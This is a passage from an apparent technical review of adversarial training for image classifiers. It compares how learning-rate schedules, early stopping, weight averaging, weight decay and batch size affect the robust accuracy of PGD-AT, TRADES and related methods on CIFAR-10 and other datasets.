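Training length also affects robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues kept the learning-rate drops at one half and three quarters of training and varied the number of epochs. Robust accuracy was 47.25% after 50 epochs, 49.89% after 100, 50.80% after 200 and 50.16% after 400. They chose the checkpoint for each run using held-out images. With the extra images, the best length was the equivalent of 400 CIFAR-10 epochs, and 800 was worse.

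Ghiasi and colleagues found the opposite trend on the same network with a cosine schedule, where 50 epochs did better than 200, possibly because a longer cosine run spends more epochs at every intermediate rate and so gives overfitting more time to begin before the rate gets very low. The cyclic schedule that Rice and colleagues stretched to 300 epochs got worse in the same way. Advice about how long to train is therefore only useful if it specifies the schedule.

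### When to stop

FastAT is the clearest example of how much a comparison of schedules depends on the checkpoint. Rice and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs with the piecewise schedule and for 50 epochs with a cyclic schedule whose learning rate peaked at 0.2.

| FastAT schedule | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise, 200 epochs | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| Cyclic, 50 epochs | not listed | 53.22 |

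The final cyclic model beats the final piecewise model by 6.6 points, but it beats the best piecewise checkpoint by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. Comparing only final models would make the cyclic schedule look far better, although early stopping with the piecewise schedule removes nearly all of that lead.

TRADES has a similar problem because its schedule includes a form of early stopping. The paper describes 100 epochs with rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, but the released code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first drop. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that drop was the best. They also trained TRADES with the longer piecewise schedule from Mądry and colleagues. Its best checkpoint was slightly better, but robust accuracy then fell much further. Which of the two schedules is better again depends on whether one keeps the best checkpoint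 or the final one.

Published methods vary widely in how long they train after the first learning-rate drop. Of the 21 methods whose settings Pang and colleagues collected, 18 use a piecewise schedule, and these train for anywhere from 1 to 150 epochs after the first drop. Two others use a cosine schedule and one uses a cyclic schedule. Pang and colleagues list only two of the 21, TRADES and the method from Rice and colleagues, as stopping training early. The others may have lost several points of robust accuracy to overfitting, with the loss differing between methods. Pang and colleagues limited this problem in their own experiments by making the first drop at epoch 100 of 110, which leaves only ten epochs for robust accuracy to decline.

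Copying a stopping point from another paper is risky. Rice and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both cut the learning rate halfway and three quarters of the way through training, but the first group found the best checkpoint shortly after the first cut and the second group found it shortly after the second. Measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training avoids having to guess when to stop.

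*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that stopping early also loses some clean accuracy. In Rice and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the best checkpoint was only 0.2 to 1.4 points lower in clean accuracy than the final model, and it was 5.6 to 8.2 points higher in robust accuracy.

### Short cyclic runs

A short cyclic run can work without a separate early-stopping rule because its learning rate is very low only at the end. The rate is below 0.01 for less than the last two epochs of the 50-epoch FastAT run, compared with 100 epochs at 0.01 or lower in the 200-epoch piecewise run. The weights in the cyclic run have a short time to settle, and training ends before overfitting lowers robust accuracy much.

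Rice and colleagues found that a cyclic schedule still needs the right number of epochs, since too few leave the network undertrained and too many cause overfitting, as in runs with other schedules. Choosing the cycle length therefore replaces choosing a checkpoint. This can take more work, because each length needs a new run, whereas a single piecewise run produces many checkpoints to compare.

Wong and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate for several training methods on CIFAR-10, raising it as far as they could without making the training loss diverge. They then trained each method for different numbers of epochs, three times each, and measured the final models' robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. PGD-AT with a seven-step attack took 10 epochs to reach 45%, FastAT took 15 and FreeAT took 80. The original code from Mądry and colleagues trains for 205 epochs.

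Total training time for PGD-AT fell from about 83 hours to 17 minutes, only partly because of the shorter schedule. Cutting 205 epochs to 10 makes training about 20 times faster. Each epoch also ran about 14 times faster because Wong and colleagues used a different network and lower-precision arithmetic. The 10-epoch schedule was good enough to produce a useful model with 45% robust accuracy, but the same network reached 50.69% in 69 minutes when trained for more epochs.

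With single-step methods such as FastAT, a long schedule can also lead to what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the weak training attack but loses all resistance to stronger ones. Robust accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images, where it would keep rising in ordinary robust overfitting. They report that some schedules and training lengths make this failure more likely.

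When Rice and colleagues trained FastAT with the 200-epoch piecewise schedule, the recommended attack step of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting, so they reduced it to 7/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for the same schedule, averaged over three random seeds. Single-step training from a random starting point produced 91.21% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A variant that starts the attack from stronger random noise reached 36.98% robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues had reached 46.06% with random-start training on a cyclic schedule of about 30 epochs. The attack steps and tests may differ, but the gap between 46% and zero is far larger than any effect of the schedule on PGD-AT.

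### Warm-up

A cyclic schedule begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. Pang and colleagues tested whether adding a warm-up to a piecewise schedule would help PGD-AT. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and raised the rate linearly to 0.1 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs.

| Warm-up of the learning rate | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
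| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 10 epochs | 82.45 | 53.43 | 48.26 |
| 15 epochs | 82.64 | 53.29 | 48.12 |
| 20 epochs | 82.31 | 53.35 | 48.37 |

All three warm-ups gave slightly lower robust accuracy, but the differences are at most 0.4 points and could easily be chance. Pang and colleagues also tried starting with a weak attack and raising its limit to 8/255 over the same periods, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 48.17% and 48.48%. A warm-up on its own does little for an ordinary PGD-AT run.

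### Averaging the weights instead

Lowering the learning rate helps partly because it reduces the fluctuation in the weights from one update to the next. Weight averaging reduces the same fluctuation without changing the rate. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, w′, and after every update moves it slightly towards the current weights w:

w′ ← τw′ + (1 − τ)w

Training continues with w as usual, and the trainer uses w′ only for testing. The average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − τ) steps, or 400 steps at τ = 0.9975.

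Gowal and colleagues tested averaging with the piecewise schedule on WRN-28-10. Without averaging, robust accuracy was 50.80%. Short averages, with τ between 0.95 and 0.975, made no difference. Values from 0.9875 to 0.9925 gave about 51.4%, and 0.9975 gave the best result, 52.31%. With the extra training images, the best value was 0.995, which raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.14%. A longer average, at τ = 0.999, lowered robust accuracy to 57.16%.

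Weight averaging can stand in for a lower learning rate in some respects. In the learning curves, the averaged weights reached about 50% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack early in training, well before the rate dropped. Their accuracy also stayed close to its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

Averaging weights doesn't remove the need to stop training early, however. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 and cut the learning rate tenfold two thirds of the way through. After the cut, the robust accuracy of the averaged weights slowly declined as well, because older weights gradually count for less in the average and overfitted ones make up more of it.

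They therefore expected averaging to help most when the underlying network keeps its robust accuracy after the drop. To test this, they used MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. Without averaging, MixUp prevented the decline but had a lower peak than ordinary training, which only shifts and flips the images. With averaging, MixUp overtook ordinary training, and its robust accuracy kept rising until the end. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, worked better than MixUp. Their best model with CutMix and averaging reached 60.07%, compared with 57.14% for the strongest earlier model trained without extra images.

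Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, tried to limit overfitting by combining weight averaging with training partly on the softer predictions of other trained networks, instead of on the correct labels alone. They tested the combination on five datasets with PGD-AT, TRADES and single-step training, and report that it reduced robust overfitting.

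With averaging, the choice of schedule can matter much less. When Gowal and colleagues combined averaging with the extra images and a much larger network, WRN-70-16, robust accuracy was 0.24 points higher with the cosine schedule than with the piecewise one. That is about the standard deviation of their repeated baseline runs, so the two schedules were practically tied.

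## How do weight decay and the learning rate act together?

In most layers of a modern image classifier, weight decay affects training mainly by making each update larger relative to the weights. Raising the learning rate does the same directly. A result for one value of λ therefore holds only for the learning rate, schedule and batch size used with it, and some of the robust accuracy gained from a larger λ may come from faster learning.

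### The effective learning rate

The networks in these experiments use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. If all the weights feeding into this step double, the mean and standard deviation double too, and the result stays the same. For such a layer, L(αw) = L(w) for any α above zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

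∇L(αw) = ∇L(w) / α

so halving the weights doubles the gradient. Now write w as its length ‖w‖ times a vector u of length 1. One step of SGD turns ‖w‖u into ‖w‖u − (η/‖w‖)∇L(u), and dividing by ‖w‖ leaves

u ← u − (η/‖w‖²)∇L(u)

The layer's output depends only on the direction u, which changes at an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖². van Laarhoven (2017) derived this rate in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* and concluded that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect of its own in such a layer. The weights can always shrink without changing what the layer computes, so the penalty doesn't rule out any solution. But it keeps ‖w‖ small, which keeps the effective learning rate high.

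Without decay the weights would keep growing. Stretching w does not change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to w and every gradient step makes w slightly longer. If G is the length of the gradient when w has length 1, one step with decay gives

‖w‖² ← (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

The growth and the shrinkage cancel when, to a close approximation,

‖w‖² = G√(η/2λ), which makes the effective rate √(2ηλ)/G

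Once the weights reach this balance, λ and η matter only through their product. The effective learning rate is then proportional to √(ηλ), which follows from combining van Laarhoven's formulas for the weight norm and the effective rate. The paper prints √(η/λ) instead, but only √(ηλ) fits its finding that the best η is inversely proportional to λ.

If G stays the same, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 at a fixed η multiplies the balanced effective rate by √5, or about 2.2. In that case, the weight-decay comparison by Pang and colleagues could partly be a comparison of effective learning rates.

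### Tests of the explanation in ordinary training

van Laarhoven trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of η and λ, and the best η did fall in inverse proportion to λ. When each update ended by rescaling the weights to length 1, λ had almost no effect except at large values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018; not the TRADES group) ran a more direct test in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. On CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the clean accuracy of a 32-layer residual network from 73.61% to 77.73%. They then trained the network without decay, but after every epoch rescaled each layer's weights to their length at the same epoch of the run with decay. Rescaling changes the effective learning rate without changing the predictions, and it closed almost the entire accuracy gap. Without decay or rescaling, the growing weights cut the effective learning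 rate tenfold within 50 epochs.

The explanation doesn't cover every layer. No normalisation follows the output layer, so decay there limits the network's raw scores. Zhang and colleagues found that applying decay to that layer made little difference. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that decay shrinks the output layer's weights much less than those of normalised layers. In a pre-activation residual network, such as the WRN-28-10 that Ghiasi and colleagues used, the second convolution in each block is another partial exception. The network adds its output to the block's input before the next normalisation, so rescaling that convolution alone changes the result.

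D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, give an explanation that does not depend on normalisation. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can keep lowering the cross-entropy by enlarging its weights. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients and their random variation between batches. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the loss and this variation above zero while the learning rate is high. They conjecture that the variation steers training towards networks whose outputs change less when the weights change.

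In their experiments, runs with the same λ but different initial learning rates ended with the same weight norm and training loss but different test errors, so a small final norm doesn't fully explain the benefit of decay. When they trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, test error was lowest at an intermediate value of the product ηλ. Both explanations therefore imply that someone who changes η should expect to change λ too.

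All these experiments use ordinary training. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' rescaling test with PGD-AT would show how much of weight decay's effect on robust accuracy comes from the effective learning rate.

### How long decay takes to act

With SGD and momentum μ, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in roughly (1 − μ)/(ηλ) steps. For μ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.1/0.00005 = 2,000 steps, or about 5 epochs at 391 steps per epoch. The table gives the shrinkage time for other settings.

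| λ | Epochs at η = 0.1 | Epochs at η = 0.01 | Epochs at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 26 | 256 | 2,558 |
| 0.0002 | 13 | 128 | 1,279 |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 51 | 512 |

In a run that stops soon after the first drop in the learning rate, weight decay has nearly all its effect before the drop. Pang and colleagues trained for ten epochs after the drop, in which decay alone would shrink the weights by about 10% at λ = 0.0005 and 2% at λ = 0.0001. The original TRADES code stops one epoch after its first drop, so decay has even less time to act. If λ changes the robust accuracy of such models, it must do so mostly by changing the weights the network has when the rate drops.

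In longer runs, the effective rate partly recovers after η drops. A tenfold drop in η at first cuts the effective rate tenfold, because the weights are still at their old length. But the balanced value of ‖w‖² is proportional to √η, so the weights slowly shrink and the effective rate climbs back to about a third of its value before the drop. At λ = 0.0005, and assuming G stays constant, most of this recovery happens within the 50 epochs that Rice and colleagues trained at η = 0.01, but not within the few epochs between the drop and their best checkpoint. The schedule therefore determines only part of how the effective rate changes, and much of the rest depends on λ.

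Lowering λ in step with η would prevent the recovery, because the balanced length depends on η/λ. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tests this rule, which Defazio had proposed earlier, by multiplying λ by the current learning rate divided by its peak. The rule is meant to stop gradients from growing late in training. It was tested on large-scale models without adversarial training.

### Dropping the rate early when λ is small

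Pang and colleagues found that networks with a small λ began to overfit well before epoch 100, so the learning-rate drop at that epoch may have come too late. To check this, they retrained WRN-34-10 with λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.0002 and moved the two drops to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched that of the λ = 0.0005 run, but robust accuracy remained lower. They show this only as learning curves and don't report the size of the remaining gap.

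The result rules out the explanation that a small λ does worse only because the network overfits before the learning rate drops. A low effective learning rate could still be the cause, because moving the drop earlier widened the difference in total decay. Forty epochs at η = 0.1 contain about 1.6 shrinkage times for λ = 0.0001 and 3.1 for λ = 0.0002, while 100 epochs contain about 20 for λ = 0.0005.

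A fairer test of the effective-rate explanation would hold ηλ constant, for example by training with η = 0.5 at λ = 0.0001 or η = 0.25 at λ = 0.0002. Pang and colleagues did not report such runs. Rice and colleagues tried η = 0.5 and lost 4.3 points, but they left λ at 0.0005, so ηλ also rose fivefold. Ghiasi and colleagues varied η and λ together on a grid in ordinary training and found that the best value of each depends on the other.

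### Batch size changes the decay too

Pang and colleagues also varied the batch size, keeping λ at 0.0005 and training for 110 epochs. For each size they tried the usual initial learning rate of 0.1 and a rate scaled in proportion to the batch size. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-10.

| Batch size | Initial η | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, PGD-10 (%) | WRN-34-10, clean (%) | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 (%) |
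|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 80.08 | 51.31 | 84.20 | 54.69 |
| 64 | 0.05 (scaled) | 82.44 | 52.48 | 85.40 | 54.86 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 86.07 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 83.33 | 52.20 | 86.21 | 52.90 |
| 256 | 0.2 (scaled) | 82.24 | 52.52 | 85.89 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 83.40 | 50.69 | 86.29 | 50.17 |
| 512 | 0.4 (scaled) | 82.16 | 53.36 | 86.47 | 55.49 |

On WRN-34-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate lowers robust accuracy by 6.4 points and raises clean accuracy slightly. Scaling the learning rate to 0.4 recovers 5.3 of the lost points.

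Weight decay may be the reason. Making the batch four times as large means a quarter as many updates per epoch, and so a quarter as much decay. At η = 0.1, training with batches of 512 and λ = 0.0005 applies the same decay per epoch as training with batches of 128 and λ = 0.000125. The next table uses this conversion to compare the WRN-34-10 runs at η = 0.1 with the runs in which Pang and colleagues changed λ itself.

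| Batch size | λ used | λ giving equal decay per epoch at batch 128 | PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 49.45 |
| 512 | 0.0005 | 0.000125 | 50.17 |
| 128 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 52.08 |
| 256 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 52.90 |
| 128 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 56.60 |
| 64 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 54.69 |

Robust accuracy rises steadily with the converted λ up to 0.0005, whether the change comes from λ or from the batch size. This is the best sign in these experiments that the combined setting matters in adversarial training as well. It can't show that decay is the cause, because a larger batch also reduces the random variation in the gradient by the same factor. Decay per epoch can't fully explain the results either, because with batches of 64 and a scaled rate of 0.05 it equals the default, yet robust accuracy is 1.7 points lower. The figures also come from single runs. Pang and colleagues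 give AutoAttack results only for the three runs with batches of 128, where robust accuracy also rises with λ.

### Decay and sharpness

The two settings also interact through the curvature of the loss. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. With learning rate η and sharpness s, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom of the curve in that direction by 1 − ηs. When s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Sharpness often rises during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it, a state called the edge of stability. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200, so the network can move into much sharper regions.

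Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay slows the rise in sharpness. In convolutional networks, decay also reduced the swings in sharpness once it reached the limit. In networks with only fully connected layers, enough decay made sharpness settle at a lower value. With the learning rate and the decay coefficient both at 0.02, it settled near 80, although the usual theory predicts almost 100.

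These experiments use ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10, with decay coefficients around 0.01 to 0.02, which is at least 20 times the usual value in adversarial training. If decay has the same effect at lower values and on adversarial examples, a larger coefficient would keep the network in flatter regions for longer after the learning rate drops. Measuring this would take care, because halving the weights of a normalised layer quadruples its sharpness without changing its output.

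### Adaptive weight decay

At a fixed λ, the balance between weight decay and the loss gradient shifts as the gradient and the weights change size. Ghiasi and colleagues' adaptive weight decay instead aims to keep the size of the decay term at a constant fraction, λ_awd, of the gradient's size. The user chooses λ_awd. For each batch, training proceeds as follows.

1. Attack the images and compute the cross-entropy on the altered versions.
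2. Compute the gradient ∇w of that loss with respect to the weights.
3. Set λ_t = λ_awd · ‖∇w‖ / ‖w‖, using the norms of the whole network.
4. Smooth the result by adding 0.9 of λ_t to 0.1 of the previous smoothed value.
5. Update the weights with the smoothed value in place of λ, treating it as a constant.

At λ_awd = 0.022, the norm of the decay term λ_t w is 2.2% of the gradient norm, before smoothing. If the gradient norm doubles while the weight norm stays the same, λ_t doubles as well. The extra computation is negligible because training already computes the gradient.

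Ghiasi and colleagues compared the method with the best fixed λ from their grid. Both used a cosine schedule over 200 epochs. The table gives the weight norm and the accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | AutoAttack, fixed λ (%) | AutoAttack, adaptive (%) | ‖w‖, fixed λ | ‖w‖, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19 | 50.03 | 35.58 | 7.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53 | 27.15 | 51.32 | 13.41 |
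| Tiny ImageNet | 16.73 | 19.74 | 25.62 | 15.01 |
| SVHN | 44.16 | 47.10 | 102.11 | 5.39 |
| FashionMNIST | 78.73 | 79.24 | 14.39 | 9.05 |
| Flowers | 32.35 | 39.22 | 19.94 | 13.87 |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 4.8 points and clean accuracy by 2.8, while the weight norm fell to a fifth. If every layer were normalised and shrank by the same factor, the effective learning rate would be 25 times higher at the same η, so the method changes much more than the penalty's strength. The network still fits its training images. Subtracting the L2 penalty from the reported training loss leaves a cross-entropy of about 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the fixed λ.

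Adapting the learning rate instead of the weight decay did not have the same benefit. The LARS optimiser sets each layer's learning rate from the ratio of its weight norm to its gradient norm. On a ResNet-18 with a fixed λ, replacing SGD with LARS changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 points at the one LARS setting reported. Adaptive decay added about 3.6 points with either optimiser.

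Ghiasi and colleagues also report that adaptive decay is less sensitive to η, though they show this only for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, at a learning rate of 1.0, adaptive decay reached 77.6% clean accuracy, while a fixed λ of 0.0005 reached only 7.9%. The two were nearly equal at a rate of 0.1 (80.7% and 80.5%), and both did poorly at 0.001 (63.8% and 62.1%). The method therefore protects mainly against a rate that is too high. The fixed λ was at a disadvantage at 1.0, since keeping ηλ the same as at 0.1 would have required lowering λ to 0.00005.

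The balance between growth and decay may explain why η matters less. Replacing λ with λ_t in the earlier calculation gives a balanced effective rate of 2λ_awd/G, which doesn't depend on η. A very low η is still a problem because the weights take too long to reach that balance. By the same reasoning, the effective rate could eventually recover completely from a sudden drop in η, so results with a cosine schedule may not apply to a piecewise one.

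### How strong was the baseline?

The 4.8-point gain depends on a training length that is poorly suited to the fixed λ. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison at four training lengths, choosing a new fixed λ for each but keeping λ_awd the same.

| Epochs | AutoAttack, tuned fixed λ (%) | AutoAttack, adaptive (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 4.6 |
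| 200 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| 300 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 4.3 |

When each method is trained for its own best length, adaptive decay leads by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 lead is larger than the variation between repeated searches, which is about one point. Adaptive decay also needed no retuning when the training length changed.

Other groups have reached higher robust accuracy with a fixed λ. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% on WRN-34-10, 2.2 points above even adaptive decay, although their network, training data and attack also differ.

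Gowal and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they used WRN-28-10 and chose their checkpoints on held-out images. With a fixed λ, switching from a cosine to a piecewise schedule brought their result to 50.80%, roughly the level of adaptive decay. The gains from the piecewise schedule and adaptive decay might add up, or they might overlap because both fix the same problem. Ghiasi and colleagues used only the cosine schedule on CIFAR, so their results do not show which is the case.

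## Are these effects as large as the gains of new training methods?

Raising the weight decay λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 can improve robust accuracy more than replacing PGD-AT with TRADES. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 models on CIFAR-10 with both methods at both values of λ. The table gives the models' accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| | λ = 0.0002 (%) | λ = 0.0005 (%) | Gain from λ (points) |
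|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.5 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.9 |
| Gain from TRADES (points) | 2.2 | 1.6 | |

TRADES beats PGD-AT by about two points when both use the same weight decay, but PGD-AT at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.25 points. With these values swapped, TRADES leads by 5.1 points. A paper that left each method at its code's default weight decay could therefore report anything from a small loss to a large gain for TRADES. On WRN-34-20 the range is wider, from a 2.1-point lead for PGD-AT to a 5.2-point lead for TRADES.

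λ looks even more important under the PGD-10 attack. The higher λ adds 4.5 points for PGD-AT and 2.8 for TRADES, while switching from PGD-AT to TRADES adds 2.5 points at the lower λ and 0.8 at the higher one.

Raising λ also lowers clean accuracy less than switching to TRADES does, by at most 0.5 points compared with 1.6 to 2.0.

### How well the runs match

The gains from λ are more certain than the gains from TRADES, because Pang and colleagues changed only λ within each method, while the training schedule may also differ between methods. They state that all their models trained for 110 epochs, but they also say their retrained TRADES model differs from the original only in λ, and the original TRADES code stops after 76 epochs.

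The two methods may also start their training attacks differently, because Pang and colleagues built on the released code for each. The TRADES code starts the attack from slight Gaussian noise, whereas the code from Rice and colleagues starts it from a random point anywhere within the limit.

During the training attack, every network in the table uses batch normalisation in train mode, which normalises values using the current batch. The original TRADES code instead uses eval mode, which relies on running averages from earlier batches. In eval mode, raising λ improves TRADES by 2.3 points, still slightly more than its 1.9-point lead over PGD-AT at λ = 0.0005.

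Most of these figures come from single runs. The exception is TRADES at λ = 0.0005 in eval mode, which Pang and colleagues trained five times on WRN-34-10. Its accuracy averaged 53.94% with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If the other settings vary as little, a difference of two or three points cannot be due to chance, but the order of two effects 0.4 points apart could be.

### Early-stopped PGD-AT against TRADES

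Rice and colleagues concluded that PGD-AT with early stopping performs as well as TRADES, and that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all recent methods. Under the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, their best PGD-AT checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 55.9% for the best checkpoint from their own TRADES run and 56.6% reported in the TRADES paper. The gap between their two models was also 1.8 points under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack.

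They ran TRADES from its public code to avoid differences in implementation. They replaced its schedule with the one they used for PGD-AT but mention no change to λ. Pang and colleagues report that the code sets λ to 0.0002, while the PGD-AT model used 0.0005, so they probably compared the two methods at different values of λ.

The same mismatch in the experiments by Pang and colleagues produces nearly the same result. PGD-AT with a weight decay of 0.0005 in train mode leads TRADES with 0.0002 in eval mode by 2.0 points under PGD-10. When both use 0.0005 and train mode, TRADES leads by 0.8 points. With the mismatched settings, PGD-AT leads by only 0.65 points under AutoAttack, so part of its 2.0-point lead came from using PGD-10, the weaker attack.

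λ is therefore a likely reason for the result, but nobody has confirmed it by rerunning TRADES at 0.0005 in the setup that Rice and colleagues used. Their finding that early stopping greatly improves PGD-AT doesn't depend on this comparison. The claim that PGD-AT then equals TRADES does.

### Both methods at the same settings

Gowal and colleagues compared TRADES with PGD-AT on WRN-28-10, using λ = 0.0005 and a piecewise schedule for both. TRADES reached 51.91% and PGD-AT 50.80%. Contrary to Rice and colleagues, they concluded that TRADES with early stopping is better. The lead is almost five times the standard deviation of Gowal and colleagues' repeated PGD-AT runs, but half the gain TRADES shows at λ = 0.0002 in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

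They also tested MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The table compares the effect of each method with the effects of changing λ and the schedule in the same setup. Each row differs in one way from the PGD-AT baseline, with or without the 500,000 extra training images.

| Change from the baseline | CIFAR-10 alone (points) | With extra images (points) |
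|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of PGD-AT | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| MART instead of PGD-AT | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| λ = 0.001 instead of 0.0005 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| λ = 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| λ = 0.00005 instead of 0.0005 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Cosine schedule instead of piecewise | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Exponential schedule instead of piecewise | −3.1 | −1.9 |
| Half as many epochs | −0.9 | −1.0 |

When training on CIFAR-10 alone, changing the schedule has about three times the effect of changing the method. Training TRADES with this cosine schedule and PGD-AT with the piecewise one could easily have made TRADES rank lower. Changing λ has a smaller effect here than changing the method, at least between 0.0001 and 0.001. With the extra images, the loss from lowering λ to 0.0001 is as large as the gain from TRADES.

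These results differ from those of Pang and colleagues on how much λ matters for PGD-AT, but both show similar gains for TRADES over PGD-AT in wide networks. At λ = 0.0005 and the usual attack limit, TRADES leads by 1.0 to 1.9 points on WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20. On the smaller ResNet-18, which only Pang and colleagues tested with both methods, it leads by less than half a point. A different λ or schedule could hide gains this small.

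Using the same settings for each method may still favour one of them. Gowal and colleagues note that the best schedule could differ between PGD-AT and TRADES, and that their piecewise schedule came from years of tuning for adversarial training. Pang and colleagues tried only two weight decay values for TRADES, and the higher one, 0.0005, gave better results, so an even higher value might improve TRADES further.

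### Retraining TRADES with a larger λ

Pang and colleagues write that raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improves TRADES by about 4 points under AutoAttack and about 1 point in clean accuracy, but their own figures show a smaller gain in most cases. The limit of 0.031 in the table comes from the original TRADES code and is slightly below 8/255.

| Network | Limit | Batch normalisation | AutoAttack, λ = 0.0002 (%) | AutoAttack, λ = 0.0005 (%) | Gain (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
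|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | train | 51.52 | 53.51 | 2.0 | +0.3 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | eval | 51.85 | 54.64 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | train | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | eval | 51.54 | 53.80 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | train | 51.18 | 54.22 | 3.0 | +1.4 |
| WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | eval | 50.59 | 54.39 | 3.8 | +1.0 |

Only the last row fits the claim in the text. The average gain over the six rows is 2.8 points.

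The gain is even smaller compared with the TRADES model that its creators released. That model scores 53.08% at the 0.031 limit, 1.2 points below the retrained model's average of 54.28% over five runs. The released model used λ = 0.0002, yet it scores 1.2 points higher than the version retrained with the same λ. The schedule could explain this second gap, because networks with a small λ overfit early. If Pang and colleagues did train TRADES for 110 epochs instead of 76, the longer run would have hurt the model with the lower λ most.

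Even a difference of 1.2 points was enough to change the ranking of published methods. At the 8/255 limit, the four best earlier models that Pang and colleagues list, all trained without extra images, scored between 52.84% and 53.74%. The retrained TRADES model scored 53.94%, beating all four, although two of them used the larger WRN-34-20. The four earlier scores span 0.9 points, about a third of the average effect of λ on TRADES.

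The self-adaptive training model from Huang and colleagues scored 53.34% at the 0.031 perturbation limit, 0.3 points above the released TRADES model, but it used a weight decay of 0.0005 and TRADES used 0.0002. When both models use the same weight decay, TRADES is ahead by 0.9 points. The learning-rate schedules still differ in that comparison, since Huang and colleagues used a cosine schedule over 200 epochs.

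### The settings behind 21 published methods

Such mismatches were common. Two methods picked at random from the 21 that Pang and colleagues list use different values of λ two times out of three. All three common values, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, still appear among the nine methods dated 2020, so the field had not settled on one by then. Pang and colleagues attribute the popularity of 0.0002 to Mądry and colleagues, whose work many later papers built on.

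The initial or peak learning rate ranges from 0.01 to 0.3, and the batch size from 32 to 256. Three of the four methods with the lowest λ also have the lowest learning rate. The product ηλ, which sets how fast the weights shrink, therefore varies by a factor of 100 across the list, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, while λ alone varies by a factor of 5.

Published models can also differ widely at the same λ. With λ = 0.0002, the PGD-AT model from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, nine points below the released TRADES model. Mądry and colleagues trained for about 200 epochs without early stopping, while TRADES stopped one epoch after its first learning-rate drop. When Pang and colleagues trained PGD-AT at the same λ with a late learning-rate drop and kept the best checkpoint, it reached 48.72%. This closes about half of the gap without changing the method, although the code and the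 network also differ slightly.

### Other methods at equal settings

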